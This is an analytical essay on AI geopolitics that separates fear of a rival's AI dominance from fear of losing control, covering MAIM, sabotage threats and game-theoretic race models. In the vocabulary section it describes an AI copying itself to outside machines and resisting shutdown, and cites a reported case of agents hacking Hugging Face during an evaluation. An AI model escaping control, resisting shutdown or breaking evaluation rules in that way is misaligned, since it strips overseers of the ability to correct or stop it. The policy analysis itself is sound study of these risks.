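# Fear of Rival Dominance and Fear of Losing Control as Grounds for AI Restraint

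## Two reasons to want a rival's AI project stopped

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several very large companies are trying to. Since early 2025, strategists have argued about what a government should do when a rival country looks likely to build it first. One proposal is to threaten to sabotage the rival's project. A government might make such a threat because it fears being ruled by a rival whose superintelligence obeys orders, or because it fears a superintelligence that obeys no one. Writers often mention both fears in the same paragraph, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

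### The vocabulary

No one knows how far a superintelligence would surpass people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The route to it that most worries strategists is fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AI systems designs its successors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this an intelligence recursion. They imagine a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and then copy it 10,000 times, which in theory equals the labour of a million researchers. Even if almost all of that labour were wasted and AI development sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The rest of the world might not change that fast, since, as the sceptics cited by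 Rendall and colleagues point out, even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people who hold it intend. Some definitions also cover the system's goals and values, but much of the research uses a narrower sense because scientists cannot yet tell what goals today's systems have, if any. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this narrower sense as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The standard illustration of failure is the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets what he asked for rather than what he wanted. Something similar happens in training, where developers reward a stand-in for the behaviour they want and capable systems find ways to get the reward without behaving that way.

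An aligned superintelligence, as defined here, does what the state controlling it intends, whether or not that intention is kind. If a government orders its superintelligence to disarm neighbouring countries and the system does so, the system is aligned. "Aligned" therefore does not mean "safe" here, because a controlled superintelligence may be good or bad for everybody else.

In the opposite case, loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and no human can stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as one or more general-purpose systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader, covering any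 loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The severe sense is the relevant one here. For example, a system in the middle of a recursion might copy itself to machines its developers do not run and resist every attempt to switch it off, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its aim, whatever that is. Such a system need not hate anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builder of a hydroelectric dam who floods an anthill without bearing the ants any malice.

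Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It would require AI systems to have both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, assessed that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels well short of what loss of control would take. Events since then bear mostly on propensity. Rendall and colleagues see evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking the rules meant to constrain them, and cite reports of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. That is serious rule-breaking, but it is still some way from a system that nobody can stop.

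A state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that it can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Conquistadors and the Aztecs to illustrate what sole possession of superintelligence might amount to. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue adversaries widely but their nuclear weapons still deterred it from the most extreme actions, from a "strategic monopoly", in which those weapons would no longer deter it, for instance because it could find every hidden submarine or shoot down every missile. Its rivals' fate would then depend on its will, so only the monopoly would count as decisive. The threshold is high and changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating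 the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The two fears therefore differ a little, because a rival would need a decisive advantage before it could rule anyone, while an escaped AI could do irreparable damage without one.

Deterrence means shaping a rival's perception of risk so that it chooses not to act. The familiar example is nuclear deterrence. In 1953, Robert Oppenheimer wrote of two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies this image to the current contest between Washington and Beijing.

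A preventive war is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive one hits a rival that is about to strike. An air force that bombs enemy planes while they are fuelling for a raid acts pre-emptively. Early in the nuclear age, Bertrand Russell suggested attacking the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both attacks would have been preventive. Writers on AI use the two words loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe sabotage of AI projects as "preemption" and liken it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear development, but disabling an unfinished project is preventive on the usual definition.

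### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The debate centres on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole possession of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before it finishes. This expectation is meant to deter states from trying.

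MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. The forecast is that great powers are already close to this situation, whether they like it or not, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating forms of interference, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical attacks on datacentres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. They advise states to make the standoff orderly by telling each other what the steps of escalation are, building datacentres away from cities, and accepting inspections, so that nobody mistakes a facility running consumer chatbots for an attempt to gain world power. They deny that they advocate attacking anyone's facilities, and compare their work to the Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction.

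The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. A nuclear threat promises punishment after an attack, whereas the threat in MAIM is to stop the project while it is still under way, which can deter even if the victim never learns who stopped it. Critics have questioned whether such threats would work. This section is about why, under MAIM, a state would make them.

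Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for a state to want a rival's AI project stopped. The rival might hurry and lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state: "If the rival state loses control, survival is threatened." The rival might also succeed in building and controlling a highly capable AI, which would directly threaten its peers' survival. Either prospect gives other states grounds to threaten sabotage.

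The argument's strength is that it does not depend on whether alignment will work, which nobody knows. A government watching a rival's datacentres can decide that it could tolerate neither a rival that dominates through AI nor one that loses control of it, and prepare to interfere. But the rival might also keep control and gain no overwhelming advantage, in which case survival would never have been at stake. The paper's own chart of how an American crash programme could end includes this outcome. The project stays under control, fails to produce superintelligence and hardly shifts the balance of power, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. States would be reacting to what a project might become before anyone could know the result.

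Both reasons also point to the same trigger, the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could be a shortcut to strategic monopoly. They also think that loss of control is the likely and default result of running one at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. So a single line drawn at recursion can serve a state whether it fears its rival succeeding or losing control of its AI.

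The fear of losing control that justifies MAIM in "Superintelligence Strategy" is narrower than the general definition, however. The paper proposes MAIM, which threatens a state's deliberate AI programme, as a response to superweapons and to a recursion running out of control. It proposes other remedies for the two other ways it says control could be lost. To stop an individual from releasing a dangerous AI agent, it recommends keeping such systems out of the wrong hands. For gradual dependence on automation, it recommends better forecasting and legal duties on AI systems.

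Hendrycks and Khoja later illustrated the two fears with different states. They argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is fear of dominance, the fear that a rival will build a controlled superintelligence and use it to rule or destroy one's own state. They add that if a state undertook a recursion, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern, because they too would suffer if nobody could control the result. This is fear of loss of control, and in principle any project can raise it, whoever runs the project.

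### The same demand from different fears

A government that fears a rival's dominance and one that fears losing control of AI will watch the same facilities, object to the same activity and demand that it stop. Sabotage also has the same effect whichever fear motivates it. This is presumably why MAIM can rest on both fears, and the distinction may not matter for making a threat. It starts to matter when the rival asks what it would have to do for the threat to be withdrawn.

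Suppose state A has caught state B preparing a recursion, and B offers to talk. If A fears dominance, it is worried about who will hold power. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states, and a state with a decisive advantage could, as Rendall and colleagues put it, turn anarchy into hierarchy. A would want assurance that B will not become dominant. A binding guarantee, a share in B's AI system, or an equally capable system of its own might be enough, if A could get any of these. Proof that B's alignment methods work would worry A more, because it would mean that B's superintelligence really will follow B's orders.

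If A fears loss of control, B's good intentions don't address that fear. A worries that the superintelligence itself will take power from every government, including B's. Sharing the system would still leave A exposed to that danger. Strong evidence that people can control the system would help, as would B's not building it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will end in a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk, which addresses the fear of losing control, and with negotiated sharing of the benefits, which addresses the fear of dominance.

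The two fears also differ in what they imply for A's own project. A state that fears dominance can, without contradiction, demand that B stop while continuing its own project, which it may well see as its best protection. President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, rules out stopping at home. The columnist Kluth attributes the same attitude to Beijing, which he thinks cannot ease off while it is slightly behind. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because, at least in public, they do not see China clearly talking or behaving as if it were racing to superintelligence.

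Fear of losing control also applies to A's own work, because the danger lies in the technology and A's engineers work with the same technology. It therefore leads most naturally to a demand that binds everyone. For example, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay in Persuasion, calls for an international prohibition on the ground that no technical solution is in sight that would keep humans in charge of AIs vastly smarter than they are, and it does not exempt American companies. A government could still hold that its own engineers are careful and only the rival's are reckless. It would then fear an accident but demand restraint only from the rival, as a government that fears dominance would.

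If A objects because B may win, A is asking B to give up a chance at dominance, and B has no reason of its own to agree. B will need a threat or a payment, and it may suspect that A wants dominance for itself. If A objects because B may lose control, B's own population is in the same danger, so evidence and argument have at least a chance of persuading B where threats might only harden its resistance. That chance depends on whether B's leaders believe the danger is real, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It also depends on whether B's leaders think losing control would be worse than losing to A. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could talk themselves into accepting a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

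Restraint here means slowing, or not building, AI that could become superintelligent. It is mutual when rivals practise it together, and it lasts only if each of them still wants it after the immediate crisis has passed. The question is which of the two fears can support lasting mutual restraint and which invites preventive war. The strength of the fear does not settle this, because a state that expects extinction has at least as strong a motive to strike as one that expects subjugation, and real governments may well feel both fears at once.

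## How to tell the two fears apart

The two fears differ in what would end them. Fear of dominance would end if the rival could not, or would not, use its AI to rule others, while fear of losing control would end if people could reliably direct and stop the AI, whoever those people were. An observer can imagine either change and ask whether the government would still object to the project. This is a better guide than the government's own account, because governments seldom say which fear motivates them, and what they say might not be true.

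### Three tests

The obedience test is to imagine that the rival's AI is certain to obey its makers, while everything else about the project, including the AI's power, stays the same. A government that feared loss of control would drop its objection, while one that feared dominance would object at least as strongly as before. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain why. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that is superior to people in virtually all cognitive capacities, and argue that nobody could use it to set up a dictatorship unless it were aligned enough to carry out the dictator's plans.

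The test has to assume that the rival's AI is certain to obey its makers, because alignment comes in degrees. A system might follow orders well enough to defeat a neighbouring country and still escape its makers' control a year later, so the neighbour could reasonably hold both fears about it. The test also has to hold the AI's power fixed. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, so America would not gain it over China merely by reaching superintelligence a week earlier. A government that is unworried by a rival's obedient AI may simply think the gap is small.

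The ally test keeps the AI the same and changes who builds it. If an ally or the state itself ran the same project, with the same methods and safeguards, fear of losing control should be just as strong, but fear of dominance should fade if the builder is an ally and vanish if it is the state itself. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect applied this test when they remarked that even allies should be gravely concerned by a recursion, since there would be just as little human oversight of it in a friendly country. Their remark is about what allies should fear and is not evidence that any ally has protested.

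An ally's objection would not show which fear is at work, because alliances end and a small country might not want even a friend to hold a decisive advantage. It is more revealing to imagine the project at home, because a government that still objected could not be afraid of a rival conquering it. Hendrycks and colleagues recount an example from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. With Nazi Germany already defeated, scientists worried that their own device might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that did not depend on who controlled it. Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, Compton set the limit at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that.

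The hostile-aims test is to ask which fear would remain if the rival could prove it had no hostile aims. Fear of losing control would remain, while fear of dominance would disappear only if the proof also covered the future, since a peaceful government may have a different leader in five years and still have the same AI. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything America could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. So a government that rejects a rival's sincere assurances may still fear only dominance.

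Patell and Guest study assurances of this sort in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). They use "restraint" in a special sense, to mean a promise not to use AI that would by default let America trample its rivals. Their definition excludes refraining from building superintelligence at all. They suggest that merely making rivals more confident that America would not trample them might be enough to prevent a preventive war. Such reassurance could work only on governments that fear dominance.

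### Hard cases

Suppose Britain watches an American project rush into a recursion with few safeguards. Britain objects, but would stop objecting if the AI were certain to obey, and it already believes that America means it no harm. This looks like fear of losing control, but Britain might object only because it does not want America to drag it into a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a national race to superintelligence is likely to provoke adversaries into threatening or undertaking military intervention, and lists this separately from the danger of losing control. To find out which fear Britain has, one would have to ask whether it would still object if no adversary knew about the project.

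A rival's careful project is harder to classify because care can take different forms. The rival may work on making its AI more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by people, though they think alignment methods could in principle avoid this. A more obedient AI would therefore reassure a government that feared loss of control and alarm one that feared dominance. The rival may also be careful by going slowly, which can ease both fears. Delay leaves more time for safety work and gives other countries time to catch up, narrowing the gap that Delaney considers decisive.

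Suppose that Washington and Beijing build superintelligence together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for an international consortium, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, and compare it with the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. If neither government could use the AI without the other's consent, neither would need to fear being ruled by the other. Both would still have to fear losing control, since two governments may be no better than one at stopping a system that outwits people. They would, however, have less reason to hurry. Moscow might fear domination by both. And if either partner could copy the AI and leave, Washington and Beijing would again have reason to fear each other's dominance.

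The tests give different results when a faction might seize a rival's controlled AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that if several people have access to such a system, any one of them could try to subjugate everybody else. Rendall and colleagues worry that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside America. A foreign government or officials in Washington might therefore trust America's present leaders completely and still object to their project. Under the ally test and the hostile-aims test, this looks like fear of loss of control, because the objection would remain even if the builder were friendly and its good faith were proven.

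Yet the AI would be doing what somebody told it to do. If it were certain to obey whoever held the controls, a coup would be at least as dangerous as before. The objection is a fear of dominance by a ruler nobody can name yet. An AI that obeyed only the lawful government would remove that fear, provided the government stayed trustworthy. So when the tests conflict, the obedience test should take priority, as long as it specifies whom the AI obeys.

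### Fears that resemble these two

A government may also worry about economic decline, which Hendrycks and colleagues discuss separately from the danger of AI-designed superweapons. They argue that as AI agents take over work, a country's economic strength may depend less on the size of its population and more on the AI chips it owns, because chips turn capital into labour. If a rival's AI could make the rival rich but gave it no new means of coercion, a government worried about economic decline would still object, while one that feared dominance would not. The two fears merge if the economic gap becomes large enough. Delaney describes how a big lead in AI could turn into a decisive economic and industrial advantage and eventually a military one, and a government that expects this has reason to fear dominance from the start.

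Fear of terrorist misuse can look like fear of loss of control because it also survives the ally test. An ally with poor security endangers its friends if somebody steals its models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, despite its limited expertise. They fear that AI could guide a similar group through designing a lethal pathogen. In that case, the AI would be obeying the terrorists, and it could do the damage without being superintelligent. If no outsider could get hold of the system, the fear of terrorist misuse would end, but the system's makers could still use it to dominate others or lose control of it.

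Accidental war through military AI is a separate danger. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. AI that fell short of superintelligence might miss something a human officer would grasp intuitively, or an adversary might trick it. Either failure could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted, but the mistake would be giving a limited machine authority over weapons. Keeping people in charge of launches would address this fear even if work on superintelligence continued, while halting that work would not by itself remove AI from the chain of command.

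### Whether the distinction is idle

Both fears are about a state losing its independence, whether to a foreign government or to a machine, and Delaney comes close to treating them as one. He counts a takeover by a misaligned AI as "no better for China" than American supremacy. This is reasonable for his purpose, because he wants to know whether Beijing would have a motive to sabotage American projects, and either prospect would supply one. He puts the chance that Beijing would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70 per cent, without needing to decide whether the United States or the AI would be in control.

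Two equally harmful outcomes can still require different remedies. If Beijing thought an AI takeover and American supremacy equally bad, proof that American alignment methods work might not reassure it, because the proof would make a takeover less likely but American supremacy more likely. An equal say in how the AI was used would address American supremacy but could leave a takeover as likely as before. A government that treated the fears as interchangeable could make a generous concession and gain no security from it.

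Delaney's method for comparing policies separates the two fears. To value an American race that China does not disrupt, he multiplies the probability of solving alignment by the value of a future under American domination. Someone can become more optimistic about alignment without becoming fonder of American domination. Hendrycks and colleagues, too, doubt that any one remedy could deal with hostile governments, terrorists and uncontrolled AI at once.

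The distinction does not matter for one remedy, a halt to every superintelligence project. A superintelligence that nobody builds can neither serve a rival nor escape human control, so a government considering such a halt does not need to decide which fear it holds. It does need to decide as soon as anyone proposes letting a project continue under conditions.

### Signs of mixed fears

Real governments have good reason to hold both fears, partly because haste justifies both. Katzke and Futerman argue that the speed a state would need to gain a decisive military advantage also raises the risk of losing control. A government that sees a rival accelerating therefore has reason to worry about the rival's success and about its carelessness, since it cannot rule out either in advance. A government's fears are also those of many people. Delaney treats America as a single decision-maker but admits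 that this is a simplification, since many private companies there make key decisions about AI.

Official statements reveal little about how much each fear motivates a government. Delaney imagines Washington giving in to Chinese threats while saying it slowed down because of its own safety worries. What a government does is better evidence, particularly where the two fears would lead it to act differently.

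The two fears can lead to different decisions about sharing safety research. A government that feared only loss of control would want its rivals to have every alignment method it knew, while one that feared only dominance would hesitate to make a rival's AI more obedient. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states have a similar incentive to share solutions to alignment, because none has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence.

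RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends something in between. It suggests that America may wish to make its competitors safer for its own sake, but should avoid helping China advance its AI capabilities, so discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. A government that followed this advice for these reasons would be showing both fears. Its caution would make more sense for AI than it did for nuclear locks, because a good alignment method may make an AI a much better instrument of state power, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

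Chip export policy is harder to interpret, because a government could withhold chips from a rival out of fear of either the rival's success or an accident. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. The loosening is also weak evidence against a strong fear of losing control, although commercial interests may have outweighed either fear.

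How a government treats its own project can be more revealing. If it slowed its own recursion while its rival pressed ahead, fear of dominance could hardly be the reason. An offer to slow down only if the rival does the same is compatible with either fear. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown, but that bargain would not show which fear had motivated Beijing. The inspections it demanded might show this. Asking to measure how far ahead the American systems were would suggest fear of dominance, and asking to check whether Americans could switch them off would suggest fear of losing control, though a government with both fears would want to know both.

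## Relative gains and shared catastrophe: the payoffs compared

A government that has both fears must weigh them before deciding whether to restrain its AI development. It can do this with game theory, by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff, and working out which choice serves it best for each thing its rival might do. The two fears affect the payoffs differently, because a rival's victory hurts one side and helps the other, while an AI that nobody controls hurts both, whoever built it.

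### Relative gains

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state judges a deal partly by its position against its rival, which scholars call a concern for relative gains. A treaty that earns a state ten billion dollars looks worse if the rival earns thirty billion. Grieco modeled a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus a penalty that grows with the rival's lead. Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this concern blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care intensely about the gap between them. Robert Powell argued the same year that states care about the gap because a rival may turn its gains into military force, so the concern should fade where war would do a state more harm than it could gain by fighting.

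Fear of a rival's dominance is a concern about relative gains of the kind Powell describes. A controlled superintelligence might let whoever holds it use force with little loss, and there are only two obvious contenders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this concern in a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability. If the coefficient is above zero, a state that pauses while its rival races on becomes less secure, and the paper concludes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for catastrophe. The paper assumes that states value relative capability over absolute safety, reasoning that defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. Its conclusion therefore holds for states that fear a rival's dominance but not losing control of AI.

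If two states are level and a catastrophe ruins both, the gap between them is still zero. A government that looked only at this gap would count that outcome as no worse than peace, and would race at any level of danger. Presumably no government thinks like this, so a useful model needs to include absolute losses as well as relative ones.

### One game, three results

Suppose that two equally capable states must each decide, once and at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. A state gets W = 100 if it wins with a controlled superintelligence, S = 60 if both hold back, L = 0 if the rival wins, and D = −100 if nobody controls the result. The numbers are arbitrary, and how bad losing really is compared with losing control is a separate matter. Let p be the chance of loss of control when one state races and q the chance when two race. If both race and control holds,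 each has even odds of winning, which is worth 50 on average. The expected payoffs are then:

- racing alone: 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p
- both racing: 50(1 − q) − 100q = 50 − 150q
- holding back against a racer: 0(1 − p) − 100p = −100p

Each table below gives one state's payoffs, and the rival faces the same ones. When the danger is low, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

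| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60 | −10 |
| **State races** | 80 | 20 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 20 rather than −10 if the rival races. So both race and get 20 each, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

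With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, it becomes an assurance game:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60 | −30 |
| **State races** | 40 | −10 |

Now a state does best by copying its rival. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone. Papers on AI also call this game a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt.

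With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, restraint is best whatever the rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60 | −30 |
| **State races** | 40 | −40 |

A state that sees its rival racing would still rather stay out. It expects to do badly, but joining in would make things worse.

If the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 60 > 100 − 200p, or p > 0.2. In general, p has to exceed (W − S)/(W − D), so the threshold falls as catastrophe gets worse or peace gets better. If the rival races, restraint is the better choice when −100p > 50 − 150q, or q > 1/3 + 2p/3. In other words, the second racer's entry has to remove more than a third of the remaining chance of keeping control. When p is 0.3, q has to be above about 0.53.

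The second threshold is much harder to meet, and high danger alone is not enough. Suppose that the rival has a 90 per cent chance of losing control and that a second racer does not raise it. Racing still has a payoff 5 points higher than holding back, because there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody ends up in charge. Shared danger can therefore make mutual restraint worth keeping, but a state gains by holding back on its own only if its entry would add enough risk.

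In a fourth combination, the risk is small if one state races and large if both do. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, a state would race against a restrained rival (for a payoff of 80 rather than 60) but hold back against a racing one (−10 rather than −25). Game theorists call this chicken. Each state wants to be the only one racing, so each has a motive to look as if it will never stop.

Concern for relative gains can undo the restraint that shared danger produces. Suppose that each state adds half a point for every point by which it leads its rival and subtracts half a point for every point by which it trails. Winning is now worth 150 and losing −50, while mutual restraint and catastrophe keep their old values because neither creates a gap. In the assurance game above, racing alone rises from 40 to 75, and holding back against a racer falls from −30 to −65. That game is a prisoner's dilemma again,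 and so is the third one, where restraint had been best whatever the rival did. Mutual restraint is now stable only if p exceeds 0.36, rather than 0.2. Whether shared danger restrains two states therefore depends on how much they mind being behind as well as on how dangerous the technology is.

### How much trust an assurance game needs

In the assurance game above, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure, but that it could require only modest trust. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. On those numbers, a state should cooperate if it puts the chance of the rival's cooperation above one in nine. The threshold is low because of the gap between 10 and 1, which reflects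 the paper's view that a race risks war and the end of liberal democracy as well as loss of control. A reader who thinks those dangers are smaller would set a higher threshold.

The same paper shows how a state that cares only about survival could still choose to build. Suppose America thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling its superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own. Building then carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and holding back a 20 per cent chance, so America builds. If America thought the chance of China building one was only 5 per cent, it would hold back, even though its own technology would be no more dangerous than before.

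*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the race to become an assurance game. With mutual restraint valued at zero, a 10 per cent chance is enough if losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who had written that deterrence could not work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". A threshold of 50 per cent follows only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. Ash's other objection, that a rival might build in secret and succeed, still holds, because even in an assurance game the state that held back would then lose badly. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

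### What the second racer adds

The essay assumes that only the winner's AI matters, since the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent it from being built. The chance of catastrophe is then the same with two racers as with one (q = p), so restraint cannot be the best reply to a racer unless catastrophe is certain. In the discussion beneath the essay, its author grants that this changes if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe. Mutual restraint could then be the only equilibrium over a range of probabilities.

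RAND's main model of the race makes a similar assumption. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two identical countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, their odds are even. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first drops to x, which is less than a half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers uncontrolled AI but also misuse and conflict between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are:

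| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates improves its prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but suffers a loss of c. If the improvement is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the loss is larger, it is a coordination game, in which both staying at baseline and both accelerating are equilibria. Abraham and her colleagues give no numbers. If, for example, A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the shared loss c would have to exceed 30 before mutual caution could last.

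If the rival accelerates, c does not affect the country's choice, because one accelerating country is enough to trigger the full harm. Accelerating is then always better, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely. Their baseline is also weaker restraint than holding back from superintelligence, since both countries keep developing AGI and one of them still gets there first. The model is therefore more informative about whether rivals would slow down together than about whether they would stop.

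Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much bleaker conclusion from the same cancellation. In his model, whoever deploys AGI first takes most or all of the prize if it is aligned, and both sides suffer ruin if it is not. Suppose that the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, alignment has a 70 per cent chance of working, each side loses 100 in ruin, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 21 − 30 − 10 = −19, and letting the rival deploy is worth −30. Each side would therefore deploy, although it expects a loss. If each side loses 1,000 in ruin instead, the values are −289 and −300, so deploying is still better by 11. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as ruin gets worse.

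The arithmetic is right, but it compares going first only with going second. If neither side deployed, both would get zero in this example, which is better than −19 or −30. Tan leaves out that option because he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this with the case Abraham and her colleagues describe, in which countries choose before the race begins. His result therefore covers only the right-hand column of a payoff table, where the rival accelerates. It gives a good reason to reach an agreement early, but it doesn't suggest that an agreement is impossible. It also assumes that the second project adds no danger of its own.

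Nobody knows how much danger a second project would add. In the simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of global catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by one of them, with safety research, lowers it to 29 per cent, and a mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27. If the first two figures were q and p in the example above, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. But the country that pauses alone starts with a lead, and a pause of more than 12 months would let the follower overtake it. The results also depend on whether the first arrival ends the danger. If it does, a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 per cent, but if the follower's own takeoff still goes ahead, the same pause leaves it at 79 per cent. Because the results depend so heavily on this assumption, they can't settle the value of q, though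 they do show why it matters.

### Caution as a matter of degree

So far each state has had two choices, but in the early model of the AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. When µ is small, reducing safety affects who wins more than capability does.

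A successful team gets 1 and a disaster gives everybody 0. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore a measure of how much they fear dominance. With two teams and µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
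|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Fear of dominance makes the teams skimp on safety, so easing that fear also makes loss of control less likely. This is the clearest reason in any of these models for a government worried about uncontrollable AI to care whether its rival feels threatened.

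Teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams can also increase the risk of disaster, which rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five when enmity is 1 and nobody's capability is known. Snidal, by contrast, expected concern about relative gains to weaken as the number of states grew. But his states could stop caring about any one rival's gains, whereas a team in this model loses the whole race whichever rival wins.

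Armstrong and colleagues leave out the possibility that nobody builds. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, come closer to that choice by letting states either pause or race. They also allow one state to be ahead, and loss of control to be worse than losing to the rival. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They find four kinds of outcome:

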